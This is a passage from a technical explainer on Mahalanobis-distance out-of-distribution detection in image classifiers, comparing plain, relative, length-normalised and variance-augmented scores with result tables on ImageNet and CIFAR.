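| Length multiplied by | Average MD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 356 |
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4,496 |

Halving the length, or shrinking it to zero, makes the input look much more familiar than a typical training example. Twenty standard deviations is less than the distance of a typical training example from its class mean, which is √1,024 = 32 standard deviations because the example's deviation is spread over 1,024 directions.

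Müller and Hein found the same pattern when they rescaled the SwinV2-B features of the NINCO images and left the in-distribution features unchanged. MD detected every OOD image when the features were scaled to twice their original length, but none when they were scaled to about half their original length or to zero.

This may explain why MD sometimes misses black images, single-colour images and other synthetic inputs that ought to be easy to detect. Such images contain little variation and often produce small activations in the network, so their feature vectors are short. But length alone is not a reliable sign of an OOD input, because in many of the networks, natural images from NINCO had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images.

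### Scaling every feature vector to length one

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

One then estimates the class means and covariance from the scaled training features and scales each new input in the same way. Multiplying z by any positive number no longer changes the score. The network needs no further training, and there is no setting to choose.

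The scaling made the features of most networks more nearly Gaussian and the class covariances more alike (see the table of deviations). It also spread the wrongly rejected images over more classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, plain MD in SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and length-normalised MD from 728. If rejections were equally likely in every class, about 900 classes would have rejected images, so some classes still fit the shared covariance worse than others.

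Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 sets of synthetic images and counted a failure whenever FPR95 was 10% or more. Plain MD failed 5 of these tests with ConvNeXtV2-B, 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with the CLIP transformer. Length-normalised MD failed none with these three networks. Normalisation helped little with ConvNeXt-B without the larger pre-training, where the number of failures fell from 16 to 15.

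The next table shows the mean FPR95 over all 44 networks.

| Score | All five sets | NINCO | Both near-OOD sets | Three far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 42.5% | 53.8% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Length-normalised MD | 34.9% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Length-normalised RMD | 38.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Scaling improved MD in 41 of the 44 networks and RMD in 39. It also removed the main reason for preferring RMD. RMD had a lower FPR95 over the five sets than MD in 29 networks with the original features, but in only eight with scaled features. Even on the near-OOD sets, where the subtraction had lowered the mean error by almost four points, it made almost no difference after scaling.

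This suggests that RMD and scaling partly remove the same noise. When a feature vector changes length, its components along the shared directions change too, which affects MD but not RMD. RMD therefore already removes some of the effect of length, so scaling has less to correct.

Results from networks trained with a contrastive loss support this reading. The loss pulls together the feature vectors of images from the same class and pushes others apart, but it compares only their directions, so training does not control their lengths. For two contrastive ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, plain MD had AUROCs of 59.0% and 64.2%, RMD had 94.5% and 94.7%, and length-normalised MD had 96.8% for both. With only ten classes, RMD cancels nearly every direction in feature space, which removes most of the effect of length. In a contrastive ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where up to 999 directions remain,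 RMD raised the AUROC only from 52.9% to 76.5%, while length-normalised MD reached 89.2%.

### Networks in which scaling does not help

Two of the three networks in which scaling made plain MD worse are augreg transformers, whose feature lengths already vary little. Changing the fine-tuning can remove that property. Another ViT-B was fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network with a different learning rate and different augmentation. It classified images slightly better, but its FPR95 with plain MD was 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for the augreg version. Scaling lowered the 54.2% to 38.2%. Accuracy and pre-training therefore do not show whether a network's features suit MD, so one has to examine the features.

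The other exception is ResNet-50, where scaling raised the FPR95 of MD from 49.5% to 52.0% and that of RMD from 62.5% to 70.4%. Scaling also made RMD worse in ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. In ResNet-50, MD got worse only on far-OOD inputs, where its FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 43.0%, while its near-OOD FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4%. In this network, length apparently carries some useful information about far-OOD inputs, which scaling discards.

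The scaled features are also another test of the idea that RMD discards too many directions in ResNets. The contrastive ResNet-50 is useful for this because plain MD failed on it completely, so there was no detection performance for RMD's subtraction to reduce.

| Network | Far-OOD, length-normalised MD | Far-OOD, length-normalised RMD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33.4% | 71.4% |
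| ResNet-152 | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 26.6% | 60.5% |

The subtraction raised the far-OOD FPR95 by 33 to 42 points in all four networks, so the pattern holds across differences in feature length and training. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the networks share an architecture and a large number of features. Measuring how well the cancelled part of MD detects far-OOD inputs by itself would show whether the hypothesis is correct.

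### How many examples a covariance matrix needs

Even when features are Gaussian, the distance can be unreliable if there are too few examples to estimate their covariance. The covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With N training examples in K classes, the estimated shared covariance has rank at most N − K, so for D features it has no inverse unless N is at least D + K.

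Having an inverse is not enough for a good estimate. Suppose we fit a single Gaussian to n examples. The training examples have an average MD of exactly D, but new examples from the same distribution average about

D / (1 − D/n).

n has to be about 11 times D for the new examples to average within 10% of D, and about 100 times D for them to average within 1%. ImageNet has 1.28 million images, over 600 times the number of features in a ResNet (2,048), so a shortage of data cannot explain the results above. For a medical dataset with a few thousand images, a shortage could be a serious problem.

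Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied this effect with simulated data. They drew points with 2,000 independent features and moved the OOD points eight standard deviations away from the mean. With 5,000 training points, new in-distribution points lay much further from the fitted Gaussian than training points did, and their distances overlapped heavily with those of the OOD points. They concluded that estimation error makes near-OOD inputs indistinguishable from in-distribution ones.

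Their figures support a weaker conclusion. They measured separation as the difference between the average distances divided by its standard error. This statistic grows with the number of test points even if the overlap stays the same, and they increased the test set along with the training set. Dividing it by the square root of the number of test points removes this effect and gives an approximate AUROC.

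| Training points | Average MD of new points, relative to D | Reported separation | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.67 | 39 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 1.11 | 95 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 1.04 | 154 | 75% |
| Covariance known exactly | 1 | – | 76% |

Estimation error accounts for about five points of the gap between MD and perfect detection here. The other 24 points are lost because adding up 2,000 squared z-scores dilutes the signal, and no amount of data would recover them.

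The loss is much greater when the covariance matrix is nearly singular. Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated two classes with 1,000 training points each and 2,000 features, so the shared covariance matrix had a rank of at most 1,998. MD's AUROC fell to about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours and needs no covariance matrix, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, MD came closer to the local outlier factor.

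They also tested real features, 2,048 from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,664 from a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. All values are AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 87.38% | 93.00% | 73.29% | 75.21% |
| MD, shared covariance | 78.18% | 91.13% | 65.65% | 81.82% |
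| MD, separate covariance for each class | 85.91% | 89.33% | 69.42% | 81.31% |
| Local outlier factor | 87.22% | 93.00% | 73.36% | 83.46% |

MD with a shared covariance was the worst of the four on both near-OOD tests. Poor fit and dilution are more likely reasons than estimation error. For CIFAR-10, the shared matrix is estimated from 50,000 images and each separate matrix from only 5,000, so the separate matrices contain far more error. But MD with separate matrices still did almost eight points better on CIFAR-100 images. Maciejewski and colleagues did not test RMD, which was designed for near-OOD detection.

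### Estimation error in the subtraction

Most of the estimation error cancels when the reference is pooled, because the identity Σ₀ = Σ + B holds for the estimated matrices as well as the true ones. Even a badly estimated shared direction therefore contributes the same amount to both distances.

The remaining error affects which directions RMD keeps. With a single discriminative direction, the estimated direction is tilted away from the true one. For new examples, this multiplies the distance between the two classes, relative to their spread, by about √(1 − D/n). If D is 40% of n, two classes that are eight standard deviations apart along the true direction are about 6.2 apart along the estimated one.

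Using a separate reference set removes this protection because its covariance is estimated from different data. Suppose the training data and the reference set have the same true covariance for 1,000 features, so their distances should cancel completely.

| Examples in each set | Standard deviation of MD | Standard deviation left after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 6 |

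With 10,000 examples in each set, almost half of the standard deviation remains after the subtraction. If the sets differ in size, the average distances also rise by different amounts. This mostly shifts all scores by the same amount, so it affects the threshold more than the ranking.

Regularisation stabilises the inverse by reducing the weight of small-variance directions. Adding 0.05 to every variance barely affects a direction with variance 1, but it cuts the contribution of a direction with variance 0.01 to a sixth. If the software mixes each matrix with its own average variance, the shared directions no longer cancel exactly.

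Suppose the average variance is 1 within classes and 1.5 in the pooled data, and each matrix consists of 95% of the original and 5% of its average. A shared direction with variance 0.01 then has a regularised variance of 0.0595 in one matrix and 0.0845 in the other. An input 20 standard deviations out along this direction has a squared coordinate of 4, so it contributes

4/0.0595 − 4/0.0845 ≈ 20

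to RMD, compared with zero without regularisation. The score regains a little sensitivity to shared directions, along with a little of their noise. Two implementations of RMD can therefore disagree about exactly the inputs that the formula says it should ignore.

### A newer score based on all the class distances

More recent work has built on length-normalised MD instead of RMD. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that an in-distribution image usually has a small distance to one class and similarly large distances to all the others. For OOD images, the nearest class stands out less, so the distances vary less between classes. They add this variation to the score:

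score = minₖ MDₖ − α Varₖ(MDₖ),

with features scaled to length one. Varₖ is the variance of an input's distances over the classes, and α sets its weight. (They use the opposite sign, so their score is higher for familiar inputs.)

Like RMD, MahaVar's variance term depends only on directions in which the class means differ. A shared direction, in which they don't differ, adds the same amount to every MDₖ, so it doesn't change their variance. But MahaVar's first term includes the shared directions. Before scaling, moving a point 20 standard deviations along one of them raises its MahaVar score by about 400 but doesn't change its RMD.

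MahaVar has a different weakness in the same simulation. The class means lie four standard deviations on either side of the overall mean, so for an input at x the two distances differ by 16x and their variance is 64x². The variance is 1,024 at a class mean and 9,216 around x = 12, where the OOD points lie beyond the class means. The extra variance term would make these points look more familiar, although RMD separates them perfectly.

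Kim and Yoon prove that in-distribution inputs have the higher variance if the class means are equally far apart, every in-distribution input lies close to its class mean, and the OOD input's feature vector is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the cosine of the angle between that vector and each class mean has to be below about 0.03 even in the best case. A near-OOD image that resembles one of the classes would probably fail this condition. A second result drops the condition but assumes that in-distribution inputs do not vary at all in the shared directions, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealised limit. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proofs.

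Kim and Yoon averaged their ImageNet results over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B, using the same five OOD sets as Müller and Hein. The CIFAR results are averages over six OOD sets for a ResNet-18.

| Score | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 80.24% | 62.86% | 88.12% | 66.85% |
| Length-normalised MD | 87.75% | 47.42% | 90.80% | 82.75% |
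| MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% | 91.12% | 83.80% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.36% | 63.07% | 91.81% | 78.35% |

Most of the improvement over plain MD comes from scaling the features to length one. The variance term helps far more when the features are not scaled, raising the ImageNet AUROC from 80.24% to 86.76%. Scaling also reduced the benefit of the subtraction in RMD. By itself, the variance term is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 59.91%.

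The gain over length-normalised MD was about 1.2 points in ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 in ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain in ViT-B to its 768 feature dimensions, which are too few for a thousand class means to all be equally far apart.

Unlike RMD, MahaVar needs OOD examples to tune a setting, α. Kim and Yoon tuned it on a validation set of OOD images and got values between 0.05 and 0.1. With α at 0.2, the validation AUROC of ResNet-50 fell from 92.75% to 89.30%. A version that uses a ratio instead of a weighted difference has no α, and it did slightly better on ResNet-50.

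Several detectors that rescale or prune a network's activations outperform MahaVar on ResNet-50 but perform poorly on transformers. SCALE, for example, averaged an AUROC of only 63.57% on Swin-B. Distance-based scores are therefore the safer choice across different kinds of network.

### How RMD compares with the newer scores

On ImageNet, RMD is well behind the best distance-based scores, although this has to be inferred from separate comparisons because Kim and Yoon's main tables do not include RMD. In Müller and Hein's tests, RMD had the lowest mean FPR95 of any detector without length normalisation, at 41.8%. ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the features outside their main directions, was 0.1 points behind. Length-normalised MD beat both by about seven points, and MahaVar improved on length-normalised MD by 2.7 points in Kim and Yoon's three networks.

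The differences on CIFAR are small. On CIFAR-10, RMD averages an AUROC of 91.4% over all six OOD sets in the earlier OpenOOD results, slightly above MahaVar's 91.1%, although the figures come from separate studies. On CIFAR-100, RMD's near- and far-OOD results from Linderman and colleagues average about 82.0%, roughly one point below length-normalised MD and two below MahaVar.
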